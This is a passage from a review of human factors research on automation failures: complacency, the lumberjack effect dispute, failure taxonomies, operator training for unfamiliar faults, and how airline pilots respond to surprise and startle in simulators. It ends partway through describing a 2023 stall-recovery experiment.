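Real automation can be far more reliable than an experiment can easily reproduce. Suppose a system handles 99.9 percent of events correctly and an operator sees 10 events per shift. On average, the operator will see one failure every 100 shifts, or two in a year of 200 shifts. About 14 percent of operators would go a year without seeing one. If the failures came in 20 equally common kinds, an operator would see any particular kind about once in ten years.

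Suppose a researcher uses the same system in an experiment where each participant sees 20 events. Only about 2 percent of participants would see a failure, so the researcher would need about 2,000 people to observe 40 failures. Researchers therefore make failures much more common than they are at work. In some driving-simulator experiments, drivers need to intervene about every three minutes.

After the first failure in an experiment, participants know that the automation can fail and what a failure looks like. Even one failure can considerably reduce their trust in the automation. Participants often miss the first failure but tend to do better on later ones. Because later failures are closer to anticipated ones, the first is by far the most informative about how people handle unanticipated failures.

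Most experiments average the detection rate over many failures. Suppose 30 percent of participants detect the first failure and 80 percent detect each of the next nine. The average detection rate is 75 percent, even though most participants missed the first failure. If training doubled detection of the first failure to 60 percent and changed nothing else, the average would rise only to 78 percent.

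One practical reason to average over several failures is that a single failure gives only one yes-or-no answer per person. If 6 of 20 untrained people and 12 of 20 trained people detected it, a standard statistical test would show that a difference at least that large would occur about 11 percent of the time even if the training did nothing, which is too often for most journals to count it as a finding.

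Bailey and Scerbo were among the few who tested whether people could detect a single failure placed somewhere in three sessions. But the participants knew their job was to look for failures, whereas a pilot in the fourth hour of a quiet flight may not expect one.

Another limitation, more important for judging the value of understanding, is that the automation in most of these experiments fails at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. They have no equivalent of the half-empty vessel in the chemical plant, from which an operator could reason that the controller would go wrong. At work, automation often fails under particular conditions, and experienced people learn what those are. The laboratory studies are therefore good evidence that people check a steady or reliable machine less, but they can't show whether understanding the machine would help people check it at the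 right times.

### The lumberjack effect

The degree of automation is higher when a computer does more of a task, especially its later steps. In the chemical plant, a computer might only collect and display readings, or it might also determine that the cooling is fading, recommend opening the valve, or open the valve itself.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Each experiment measured how well people performed the automated task, and also measured their performance when the automation unexpectedly failed, their situation awareness before it failed, or both. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Some of the experiments also provided data on workload.

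Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but they also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In one of their examples, a more highly automated navigation aid should help surgeons work faster and more accurately when it is right, but make them perform worse when it is wrong.

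The proposed explanation is that people who do less of the task know less about its current state. If this is correct, the effect concerns only operators' knowledge of that state, not their understanding of the process or the automation.

A high degree of automation can still be the better choice despite the lumberjack effect. Suppose operators make errors on 2 percent of routine events with a modest aid and 1 percent with a more automated one, but mishandle 20 percent of the modest aid's failures and 60 percent of the more automated aid's. If each aid fails once in 1,000 events, the more automated aid leads to about half as many errors overall. The modest aid is better only if mishandling a failure does more than about 25 times as much harm as a routine error, which is plausible in a nuclear plant but unlikely in an office.

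Sebok and Wickens (2017) later built the lumberjack effect and "black swans," meaning rare and unexpected failures, into tools for predicting how people will perform with a proposed design. Such tools are limited by the data behind them, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces because few existed in 2013.

### A test with licensed nuclear operators

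This gap led to a long dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, questioned why designers should rely on a model whose predictions might not hold in complex work. They then tested the model in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), using data from licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire nuclear control room.

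Eight crews of three worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. They worked by hand in one condition and with increasing help from a computerized procedure system in the other three. Each crew worked in all four conditions, with a different version of the scenario in each.

The fault resembled the one at Three Mile Island. The crew spent about 30 minutes on a routine test that opened and closed 16 pilot valves, and one relief valve stuck open. The computerized procedure could not continue because the plant had not reached the state required for the next step. The crew was supposed to close a block valve instead. A disturbance followed, such as a leak or an electrical failure, in which the stuck valve could let the plant cool too fast and lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically and the relief system was used again.

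With more automation, the crews scored higher on situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the fault. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems."

### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve had failed but the procedure system had not. In their view, a proper test would have the procedure system stop working, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition. A working fault-management aid might well improve how people handle a stuck valve.

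This objection is correct for the lumberjack effect as Wickens and colleagues define it, because a crew that deals with a stuck valve while its computer works correctly has not had to detect a computer error. But the experiment is still relevant to unanticipated failures, because operators also have to take over when an aid reaches the limit of what it can do. More automation did not make these crews noticeably worse at this, which is useful for designers to know.

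It is less clear how surprising the fault was, because each crew met a stuck relief valve in four scenarios and only the first can have been entirely unexpected. Jamieson and Skraaning later pointed out that the crews did not simply learn the block-valve solution and repeat it. Some crews never found it, and others found it at different points or did not reapply it promptly in a new scenario. The experiment therefore tested diagnosis and recovery, even if it was a poor test of whether people notice a first failure.

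The measure of awareness caused another disagreement. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters had been, and the researchers scored these ratings by their agreement with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues argued that this method measures general knowledge of the plant as much as awareness. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They preferred asking people about current values while the situation is developing.

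Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no awareness measure has been properly validated for process control, and that pausing a realistic simulation to ask questions can disrupt the work. They also noted that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness. Their trend with automation was fairly strong, explaining 30 percent of the variation in scores, and a trend that strong would arise by chance only about once in 100 times. But the critics' distinction still matters, because automation could weaken operators' knowledge of the plant's current state while preserving or even improving their knowledge of what is important, and a questionnaire about importance would not detect that loss.

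The lack of an effect on performance is hard to interpret because the study had only eight crews. With that many crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences, which would be a very large effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that statistical power might have been weak for response time and task performance. They added data from two more test scenarios in the same series of experiments and reported a power of 0.94. The effects were still far from statistically significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). This is good evidence that the small sample had not concealed a large effect. It does not rule out a small effect, and a small increase in mishandled faults could matter a great deal in a nuclear plant.

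The crews reported more trouble with being out of the loop when they had more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues thought the researchers should have given these opinions more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that operators might have been unfamiliar with the new automation or disliked it, and that the model makes no predictions about opinions. Operators can overestimate or underestimate their own performance, so their ratings justify further investigation but can't replace the missing evidence on performance.

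Finally, the study did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between better routine performance and worse handling of failures, so an experiment that measures only failure handling cannot show whether the trade-off exists.

### Defining automation failure

Skraaning and Jamieson then turned to the definition of failure itself. As Cooke summarizes their argument, counting only breakdowns of the support system is too narrow, but counting every human misconception about automation is too broad. They proposed a taxonomy that sorts failures by their mechanism:

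| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | An automatic function stops working because of a fault in its own hardware, programming or power supply | A controller loses power |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation gets bad data, conflicts with other automation or operates outside the conditions it was designed for | A faulty sensor triggers MCAS on the 737 MAX |
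| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design hides what the automation is doing or gives people misleading support | An autothrottle enters a mode the pilot does not expect |
| Human or organizational slip or misconception | People misuse or misunderstand the automation, often because of poor training or usability | An operator switches a function off by accident |

They placed slips and misconceptions outside the main group of failures that automation causes. They complained that experiments had relied almost entirely on elementary failures, in which a function suddenly stops working for no apparent reason. Real accidents tend to be more complicated, as the 737 MAX and Turkish Airlines cases show. Systemic failures, such as a bad sensor or a conflict between two functions, may also give an operator more to reason about than a random loss of function, because they leave a pattern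 of clues.

The journal invited responses and published fifteen. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and could place 93 failure events in the taxonomy. Most were interaction breakdowns in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode, so Skraaning and Jamieson had overstated how much researchers rely on sudden loss of function. But only two of the studies used a systemic failure, which supports Skraaning and Jamieson's broader complaint that experiments leave out much of what happens in real accidents.

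Van Paassen and colleagues proposed four classes that overlap with this taxonomy but include a separate class for design-induced failures. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that their first version should have included such failures. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should worry less about how automation fails and more about whether the interface shows the crew what the automation is doing. That would cover accidents that happen even though the automation performs as designed. Chiou favors allowing several definitions for different purposes, and compares this to the long-running difficulty of defining trust.

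Cooke would group slips and misconceptions with the other failures again, because a person's poor mental model may come from the design or from training that has not kept up with it. One project she describes studied a whole system of people and machines. Participants played roles such as mission control, astronauts on a space station and a lunar colony while researchers introduced emergencies. To see how a disturbance spread, the researchers measured changes in who talked to whom, where vehicles moved and how participants' heart rates varied. This approach captures more of what happens in an accident, but so many things change at once that it is harder to isolate the effect of any one person's understanding.

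A taxonomy of failures is useful for experiments mainly if people respond differently to each kind, and Skraaning and Jamieson had no evidence of this when they proposed theirs. They have since begun simulator studies of systemic failures. An experiment by Demir and colleagues, which Cooke recounts, suggests that the kind of failure can matter. Teams of three operated a simulated drone to photograph targets, with one of the researchers' assistants secretly playing the part of an AI teammate. When a display stopped providing location information, the two real participants got around this by passing the information to each other. When the supposed AI misunderstood them, only teams that kept repeating their request succeeded, and many gave up and lost the photograph. Some participants assumed they were at fault, because the AI ought to know the task better than a beginner did.

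### How far the laboratory results extend

The dispute hardly affects the findings on complacency, because Jamieson and Skraaning varied how much of the task the automation did, while Parasuraman and colleagues and Bailey and Scerbo varied how reliable it was. It is still reasonable to expect busy people to miss more failures when automation has worked well for a long time, although the size of this effect among professionals is uncertain.

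The evidence for the lumberjack effect is weaker. The effect is an average across 18 mostly laboratory experiments, and designers should not assume that it holds for every crew and every kind of aid. But one simulator study in which the aid itself did not fail is not enough to reject it. Wickens and colleagues call its application to real workplaces an open question. They note that the same problems often appear in aviation accident reports, though these leave out the failures that crews handled well.

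Another experiment with professionals was similarly inconclusive. Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid for detecting aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid worked, the controllers did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, they appeared to do better without it, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

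A decisive test would have to assign professional crews to different degrees of automation, give them an aid that works well for a long time and then makes a single error, and also measure routine performance. If 60 percent of crews with less automation caught the error and 30 percent of those with more did, the researchers would need about 42 crews in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With crews of three, one comparison would require about 250 licensed operators. Each crew could take part only once, because after the first failure it would know what to expect.

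## Experiments on training for unfamiliar faults

Unlike experiments on complacency, which vary how well the machine works, training experiments vary what people know about it. In the most direct test of whether understanding helps, researchers teach some people how a simulated plant works and others what to do when it fails, then give both groups the same faults.

The trainees have practiced some of the faults but have never seen the others, so researchers can check the prediction from Rasmussen's levels that understanding helps mainly with new faults. Because they assign trainees to groups at random, a difference in results is more likely to come from the training than from ability or experience.

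Because participants expect faults and usually get one every few minutes, the results are mostly about diagnosis and recovery, not detection.

### Early doubts about teaching theory

Bainbridge assumed that operators can find successful new strategies for unusual situations only if they know the process well enough. Earlier research had already cast doubt on this. In 1977, Shepherd and colleagues compared three ways of training people to diagnose plant failures from a control panel. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, summarize this study and an earlier one as showing that people who had learned procedures did no worse than those who had learned the principles of the system, and sometimes did better, even on new faults.

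Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, got a similar result with a simulation called PLANT. Fluid flows through a series of tanks connected by valves, and participants try to keep up production while parts of the plant fail. One group received only basic instructions. The others also received operating procedures, principles describing the dynamic relationships in the plant, or both.

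A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things. But the instructions did not affect how much people produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The groups with procedures controlled the plant more steadily, however.

The test makes it unlikely that people had failed to learn the principles. Either the principles were no use for these failures, or people could not apply them. In *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, the dissertation behind the experiment, Morris (1983) recommended restraint in teaching theory, but also more help for operators in using what they already know.

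In a separate review of troubleshooting research, also from 1985, the same two researchers concluded that teaching the theory behind a system is less effective than teaching diagnostic procedures. The view spread to others, including Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), who wrote in *Process* that the available evidence suggested operator training put far more emphasis on theory than it deserved. They also warned that results from simple simulations such as PLANT might be less valid, and built a more realistic simulation of an alcohol distillation column.

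Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, explained that companies taught so much theory because a diluted version of the physics and chemistry behind a plant is easy to write and to deliver in a classroom. Shepherd wanted to keep this teaching but combine it with practice, because people build a skill by applying what they know to practical problems. A week of lectures followed some time later by a week on a simulator separates theory from practice.

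Shepherd also thought that people who analyze a fault, probably with the help of rules, can apply that skill to faults outside the routine, while people who only recognize patterns cannot. *A Human Factors Approach to Managing Competency in Handling Process Control Disturbances* (Embrey, 2009) describes an electric pump in which a completely blocked filter and a broken coupling produce the same pressures, tank levels, flow and motor current. Only the noise differs, a rattle in one case and a hum in the other. An operator who had practiced only the blocked filter and was in a distant control room, unable to hear the pump, would confidently mistake a broken coupling for a blocked filter. A general rule, such as checking what else could cause the same readings, might prevent this mistake even if the operator had never encountered a broken coupling. The early experiments compared theory with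 procedures, but some procedures carry over to new faults much better than others.

### New faults of familiar and unfamiliar kinds

In a 1988 experiment by Patrick and Haines, some trainees studied a "technical story" about how a simulated chemical plant worked, and others studied rules of thumb for diagnosis. Everyone then practiced finding faults. The final test included faults they had practiced, new faults from the same categories, and new faults from different categories.

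The two groups did equally well on practiced faults. The group that had studied the technical story did better on new faults from the same categories, as expected if understanding helps people reason about cases they have no rule for. But neither group could solve new faults from different categories. Both groups did well at a second plant with the same components in a different layout, so their skill carried over more easily to a new plant than to a new kind of fault.

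Suppose a trainee at the single-vessel chemical plant has practiced with a jammed cooling valve. A jam in the valve on the pipe that fills the vessel is a new fault from the same category. A thermometer hanging in the air above the liquid in a half-empty vessel belongs to a different category, because nothing has broken.

Real operators are most likely to be surprised by failures like the thermometer's. Even an ordinary fault, the stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island, produced symptoms that the crew's training had taught them not to expect. If understanding helps only with the kinds of fault that people have practiced, it will help least with the failures they weren't prepared for.

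The experiment does not quite establish this discouraging conclusion. When nobody in either group can solve a problem, the test cannot show which group was closer to solving it. The theory these trainees received was not enough, but a longer course or slightly easier faults might have revealed a difference between the groups. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how different two faults are, so faults from "a different category" in one experiment may be easier than faults from "the same category" in another.

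### The spacecraft cabin simulation

Much of the later research uses the Cabin Air Management System, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life support. Automatic controllers keep the cabin's oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within set limits. The operator monitors them, takes manual control if necessary, and diagnoses and repairs faults. A repair takes a minute, and no message confirms that the diagnosis was right. The operator also acknowledges alarms and, every three minutes, records the oxygen tank's level, but these tasks are less important. If performance on them gets worse, the main job is probably taking more of the operator's attention.

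The hardest faults disable the repair system and the control panel that the operator most needs. In one, the cooler and the temperature controls both fail, so the operator can't switch on the cooler by hand. The solution is to let in more nitrogen, which enters the cabin cold, but this also raises the pressure and dilutes the oxygen. By ordinary gas laws, if the cabin is at 1,000 millibars and its air is 20 percent oxygen, adding 40 millibars of nitrogen would bring the pressure to its upper limit of 1,040 millibars and reduce the oxygen to 200/1,040, or 19.2 percent, just above the lower limit of 19. An operator who knows only that nitrogen cools the cabin could fix the temperature but push the pressure or oxygen out of range.

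In *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007) gave two groups six hours of training, with one group's training emphasizing system knowledge and the other's emphasizing procedures. Both groups then ran a simulated cabin for three hours, with noise during the middle hour. The system-trained group kept the cabin within its limits better, especially during unfamiliar and complex faults. The procedure-trained group did better on the less important tasks, and noise impaired its performance on those tasks less.

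This is the clearest experimental evidence that understanding helps people manage unfamiliar faults. It also shows that reasoning about a system leaves people less attention for other tasks. In a control room with more than 100 alarms going off, the tasks considered less important might include noticing a second fault.

### A weaker result from what are probably the same people

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell had earlier published a less encouraging analysis. Their participants were 25 students and staff from the University of Hull, who received six hours of training and completed a three-hour session with noise in the middle hour. These details match the later paper so closely that both papers probably report on the same people. The earlier paper covers only the first, quiet hour and a repeat of it eight months later, for the 17 participants who came back.

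In the system training, instructors gave lectures, grouped the faults by type, asked trainees to predict the symptoms of each, and challenged explanations that did not match how the cabin worked. The other group followed a written fault-finding guide. If they asked how the parts of the system affected one another, the instructor told them that following the procedures was most efficient.

On a six-point measure of system knowledge, the system-trained group scored 2.6 in the first session and the procedure-trained group 0.7, but the two groups performed similarly. During new faults in that session, the cabin was out of range 1.5 percent of the time with system-trained operators and 3.3 percent with procedure-trained ones. During faults that disabled a control panel, the figures were 12.4 and 13.3 percent. The differences favor system training but were not statistically significant. With groups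 of seven and ten, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit.

The researchers also found that system-trained people put more of the cabin under manual control than they could manage, and sometimes intervened without good reason. During the control panel faults in the first session, they made 1.59 manual adjustments a minute, compared with 0.47 in the other group. Sauer and colleagues suspected overconfidence but did not measure it. Unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, these operators understood the system comparatively well, but they still intervened too much.

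After eight months without practice, the procedure-trained group took 131 seconds to identify a fault, up from 92. The system-trained group's time barely changed, from 109 seconds to 113. Neither group became significantly less accurate. Understanding may last longer than memorized steps. But both groups still had the fault-finding guide, and the procedure-trained group may just have spent more time consulting it.

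The control panel faults also differ from the ones that nobody solved in 1988. Two of the three in the Hull experiment combined a practiced fault, such as a failed cooler, with the loss of the usual remedy. Operators mainly needed a new way to control the cabin, and the researchers did not score their diagnoses. The advantage that Hockey and colleagues found on complex faults is therefore good evidence that system knowledge helps with recovery, but weaker evidence that it would help someone identify a cause unlike any they had met.

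### Teaching general rules instead

If system training takes too much time or attention, teaching a few general rules might be a less demanding alternative. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues, in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, tested this on 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, whose average age was 18. All of them trained for about four hours on procedures for the cabin simulation. Nineteen also spent 25 minutes on six heuristics, or rules of thumb, three for diagnosis and three for control. One was to beware of confusing one fault with another, and another was to act even if a situation was unfamiliar. Meanwhile, the other 20 learned how Europe selects its astronauts.

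The test took place a week later. The rules were on a card beside each screen, on three posters and on a slide projected onto the wall, so forgetting them cannot explain the results.

| | With heuristics | Procedures only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong diagnoses, practiced faults | 29.6% | 48.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses, new faults | 44.4% | 58.3% |
| Control failures, practiced faults | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Control failures, new faults | 9.5% | 8.0% |
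| Control failures, complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Fatigue rating (0 to 100) | 53.6 | 36.7 |

The heuristics improved diagnosis by similar amounts on practiced faults (19 percentage points) and new ones (14). They did not improve understanding. On a 21-point test of system knowledge, the group with heuristics scored 9.6 and the other group 10.4. The heuristics probably helped by making people check more carefully before deciding, which is useful with any fault.

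The same group did worse at controlling the cabin during new and complex faults, and reported more fatigue. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the rules may have conflicted, since those for diagnosis encouraged caution and those for control encouraged action. They also think the extra effort might fade with practice. The comparison between practiced and new faults is limited because trainees got half of the practiced faults wrong, so they had not mastered them.

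In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues found a pattern closer to what Rasmussen's levels imply. Forty technical students trained for five hours on the cabin simulation and took three tests over the next six weeks. Those who had drilled the procedures were best at diagnosing familiar faults. Another group learned to shift their attention between controlling the cabin and diagnosing faults. They also received situation awareness training, in which the instructor stopped the simulation at random moments and asked what was happening and what would happen next. This combination helped with new faults. Like the system training at Hull, it made trainees predict the system's behavior while working with it.

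### The Dutch naval engineers

Students and apprentices with a few hours of training are not much like experienced operators. In *Individual differences and the effects of an information aid*, Raaijmakers and Verduyn (1996) instead gave unfamiliar fault problems to naval engineers who worked in the control centers of Dutch frigates. The number of problems an engineer solved had a correlation of 0.85 with the system knowledge available to that engineer, so differences in knowledge could statistically account for about 72 percent (0.85 squared) of the variation in the number solved.

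A correlation this strong is rare in studies of human performance, but it does not prove that knowledge was the cause, because the engineers' knowledge was not randomly assigned. More capable engineers might both learn more about the ship and reason better about faults. The engineers' level of formal education also affected how many problems they solved, and Frank and Kluge (2017) cite evidence that general mental ability affects how well people retain process control skills. Engineers who are good at finding faults could also get more of that work and learn the system by doing it.

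Ability alone is unlikely to explain the whole correlation of 0.85 between knowledge and fault-finding. If knowledge had no effect of its own, ability would need to correlate at about 0.92 with each to produce that figure, since 0.92 × 0.92 is about 0.85. Correlations of 0.7, which would already be high, would produce only 0.49. But several causes could together produce the correlation, and we can't infer from it how much better an engineer would do after learning more.

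The second experiment is more useful because the researchers changed what the engineers could know. When they provided a simple help facility to make up for missing system knowledge, correct solutions rose from 62 to 89 percent, cutting failures by about 70 percent. Engineers with electrical and mechanical backgrounds gained equally, although the electrical engineers did slightly better overall. Raaijmakers and Verduyn concluded that the 1985 review had underestimated the importance of system knowledge.

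Their result shows that missing information was holding many engineers back, and that they could use it once they had it. It does not show that a training course would have worked as well, because people have to remember what they were taught and realize that it applies. This may be why the principles taught for PLANT made no difference. An information aid, like a display that supports diagnosis, avoids much of this difficulty. But its designers have to decide what to put in it, and it is least likely to cover a failure they did not think of.

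### What kind of understanding helps, and how far

Embrey tries to reconcile the early and later findings by pointing out that trainees were helped by knowledge of the particular system rather than of general chemical engineering. They learned what the main components were, how material flowed through the plant, and which variables affected which. This is a sensible guide for course designers, but it does not fully explain the disagreement, because the principles that failed to help with PLANT also described that specific plant.

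Practice may explain more of the difference. The PLANT participants received their principles as instructions, while the system-trained people at Hull had to use theirs to predict and explain a series of faults. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it, and Shepherd's advice to teach knowledge and skill together. Jonassen and Hung (2006), in *Learning to Troubleshoot*, likewise argue that traditional teaching of either theory or procedures has failed to give people transferable troubleshooting skills. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that practice was responsible. To test this directly, researchers could teach two groups the same principles and have only one practice making predictions, while the other spends the same time on another useful activity.

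The evidence that understanding helps operators is reasonably good for new faults that resemble practiced ones and for familiar faults when the usual remedy is unavailable, but weak for faults with an entirely different kind of cause. Even the favorable results come from small groups, mostly of beginners. Experienced operators know more about their plant, which might make theory more useful to them, but they also have more rules and habits that can lead them to the wrong answer. Experiments with beginners cannot show which effect is larger.

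Operators can learn both procedures and understanding, so the choice between them is partly artificial. Hockey and colleagues recommend teaching both for safety-critical work. Embrey adds that operators should have a general strategy for putting the plant into a safe, stable state when no specific rule works, so that they have time to reason. The PLANT group that received both principles and procedures still did no better on unfamiliar failures, so giving operators both kinds of material is probably not enough.

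## Simulator tests of pilots facing the unexpected

In the experiments on unfamiliar faults, trainees knew that something would break every few minutes. Airline pilots seldom get that warning, and researchers have used flight simulators to study how much the lack of it matters. They cannot remove the warning completely, because pilots who volunteer for a simulator experiment expect something to happen, but they can mislead them about what will happen and when.

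### Practiced emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic 747 simulator. The pilots first faced emergencies as they had practiced them in training, and then in situations that training does not usually include. All 18 responded correctly to the familiar versions but frequently struggled or made critical errors with the unfamiliar ones, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

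Landman (2019) reviews this experiment and a similar one in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*. In the two experiments, pilots faced unannounced problems such as stalls, automation failures and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind). They took longer to respond when a problem surprised them, and some responded exceptionally late. Casner's pilots had trouble recognizing an unexpected wind shear and responding to it correctly.

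The same pilots had responded correctly to the familiar version of each emergency, so ignorance of the procedure cannot explain their errors. In terms of Rasmussen's if-then rules, they knew the action but did not always recognize the condition that called for it. The reason is less clear, because the unfamiliar versions came without warning and also looked different from the ones in training, and either change could have caused the errors. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner and colleagues also did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

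### Startle, surprise and reframing

The same group proposed an explanation for such errors in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017). In their model, people interpret events through a frame, a structure of knowledge built from past experience. A frame can include a mental model of a system and a sense of how a situation usually unfolds and which actions suit it. It directs a pilot's attention and allows quick responses.

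A pilot is surprised when an observation does not fit the frame. The pilot may then dismiss the observation as a mistake, add detail to the frame, or replace the frame, which Landman and colleagues call reframing. Reframing takes effort because the pilot has to look for a new explanation without using the old frame to judge which readings matter.

An incident near Brisbane in 2013 shows how people can apply the wrong frame. A Boeing 737 began to climb during its approach because the crew had accidentally selected an autopilot mode. They noticed the climb and disconnected the autopilot, which had been correcting for a slightly off-center rudder. Without that correction, the aircraft later began to bank left. The crew blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realize that it was off.

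Startle is a fast, largely physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Lightning can startle a pilot flying through a thunderstorm even if the pilot expects it. A strange instrument reading can cause surprise without startle. Surprise seems to be more common. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise effects* cites a count of 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle among US incident reports from 1994 to 2013.

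Both can cause stress, which draws attention toward whatever seems threatening and away from the person's goals. Stress also reduces working memory, leaving the pilot less able to compare explanations. According to the model, reframing is therefore especially vulnerable to stress, but errors can also occur without it. In two of Landman's experiments, non-pilots were given a false impression of which way an aircraft was banking. When they had to level it, some steered the wrong way, although the instrument showed the true angle. Landman did not attribute these errors to their being overwhelmed, because they reacted too quickly.

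### The same stall with and without warning

Schroeder and colleagues (2014) led pilots to expect one event and then gave them a stall during their final approach. Landman reports that 78 percent made errors in the recovery procedure, although they had used it many times before. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, which appears to cover the same research, adds that fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped. But these pilots never faced an equivalent stall they expected, so the results don't show how many of the errors were due to surprise.

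Landman and colleagues added this comparison by giving twenty airline pilots the same stall twice, once with warning and once without. The pilots first practiced recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. The researchers balanced the order of the two test stalls across the group. Before the unannounced stall, they told the pilots that the next part of the session concerned spatial illusions and asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale near the throttle. While the pilots were looking at the scale, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

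The researchers checked four parts of the recovery, such as whether pilots began by pushing the nose down. No pilot did better when surprised. Six did equally well, six missed one more part than before, three missed two more, and five missed three more, an average of 1.35 more parts missed per pilot. Surprise made pilots follow the procedure less closely, but all 20 still recovered without a dramatic loss of height.

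The pilots reported more surprise and startle in the unexpected stall, but not significantly more anxiety. This fits the idea that the mismatch itself caused much of the harm. Looking away from the instruments may also have contributed, since only the surprise condition included that distraction.

A newer experiment suggests that startle delays pilots more than surprise does. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight scenarios while listening to numbers, pressing a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Each extra point on a five-point startle scale was associated with a 49-millisecond delay, while surprise had no significant effect.

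The startle effect is small. The full range of the scale corresponds to only about 0.2 seconds, less than the 0.26 seconds by which an engine failure slowed pilots compared with an ordinary takeoff. More importantly, the task measured how much attention pilots had to spare in the first 28 seconds, not whether they understood the fault. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much reframing. Their result does not contradict the stall experiment, because a pilot can answer a simple question quickly and still have the wrong explanation for the aircraft's behavior.

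### Practice with unpredictable scenarios

If pilots have trouble recognizing when a skill applies, practicing that recognition should help. Landman and colleagues tested this in a 2018 experiment that became part of the thesis, using 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft that most of them did not know well.

Both groups of ten pilots practiced engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. The experimenters told one group in advance what would happen and how to respond, and these pilots repeated the same exercises under constant conditions. The other group flew each kind of fault in pairs of runs. The experimenters told these pilots only that something would go wrong before the first run of each pair, then explained the fault and the right response before the second. They also mixed up the faults for this group and varied the wind, the timing and the side on which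 the engine failed.

The main test combined familiar faults into a new problem. The right engine lost more than half its power during takeoff, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. When one engine pushes harder than the other, the aircraft turns and rolls. The pilot corrects this with the rudder and the ailerons, the panels on the wings that control roll. These controls work less well at low speed, and below about 80 knots they cannot balance the good engine at high power. Adding power, the usual response to flying too slowly, can then make the aircraft roll out of control. The pilots could avoid this by landing faster, approaching more steeply with little power, or reducing the good engine's thrust. Neither group had practiced such a landing.

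| | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage with helpful uneven thrust | 46% | 18% |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

A difference in landings this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The throttle settings suggest that the first group did better because its pilots understood how power, speed and control were related. Three pilots in the other group, by contrast, responded to losing roll control by adding power.

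Three pilots in the unpredictable group had lost roll control during practice, so they had already experienced the main hazard of the test. This may explain part of the result, although the difference remained significant without them. The experiment also changed predictability and variety together, so it cannot show which one helped. The test came right after practice, so it did not measure whether the benefit lasted.

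Both groups also faced a different surprise, in which the displayed airspeed gradually dropped below the true airspeed. Pilots could discover this by comparing the displayed airspeed with the aircraft's pitch, climb rate and ground speed. Those with unpredictable practice took an average of 118 seconds to name the fault and the others took 136, but the difference was not significant. A test with only ten pilots per group could easily fail to detect a real benefit. Still, the result resembles the 1988 finding that training did not carry over to new categories of fault, and it provides no evidence that half an hour of unpredictable practice helps pilots handle surprises in general.

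### Letting pilots watch a stall develop

Some flight instructors worry that letting trainees fly into a stall teaches them to ignore alarms, while others think trainees need to see how a stall develops. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, compared the two approaches with 40 airline pilots.

Twenty pilots slowed the aircraft themselves and watched the warnings build up before they recovered. The other 20 began each exercise in a paused simulator, at the point where they had to recover. Both groups practiced recovering at three stages, from the first low-speed alert to a stall that had rolled the aircraft to 45 degrees. They then faced an unexpected stall after takeoff.

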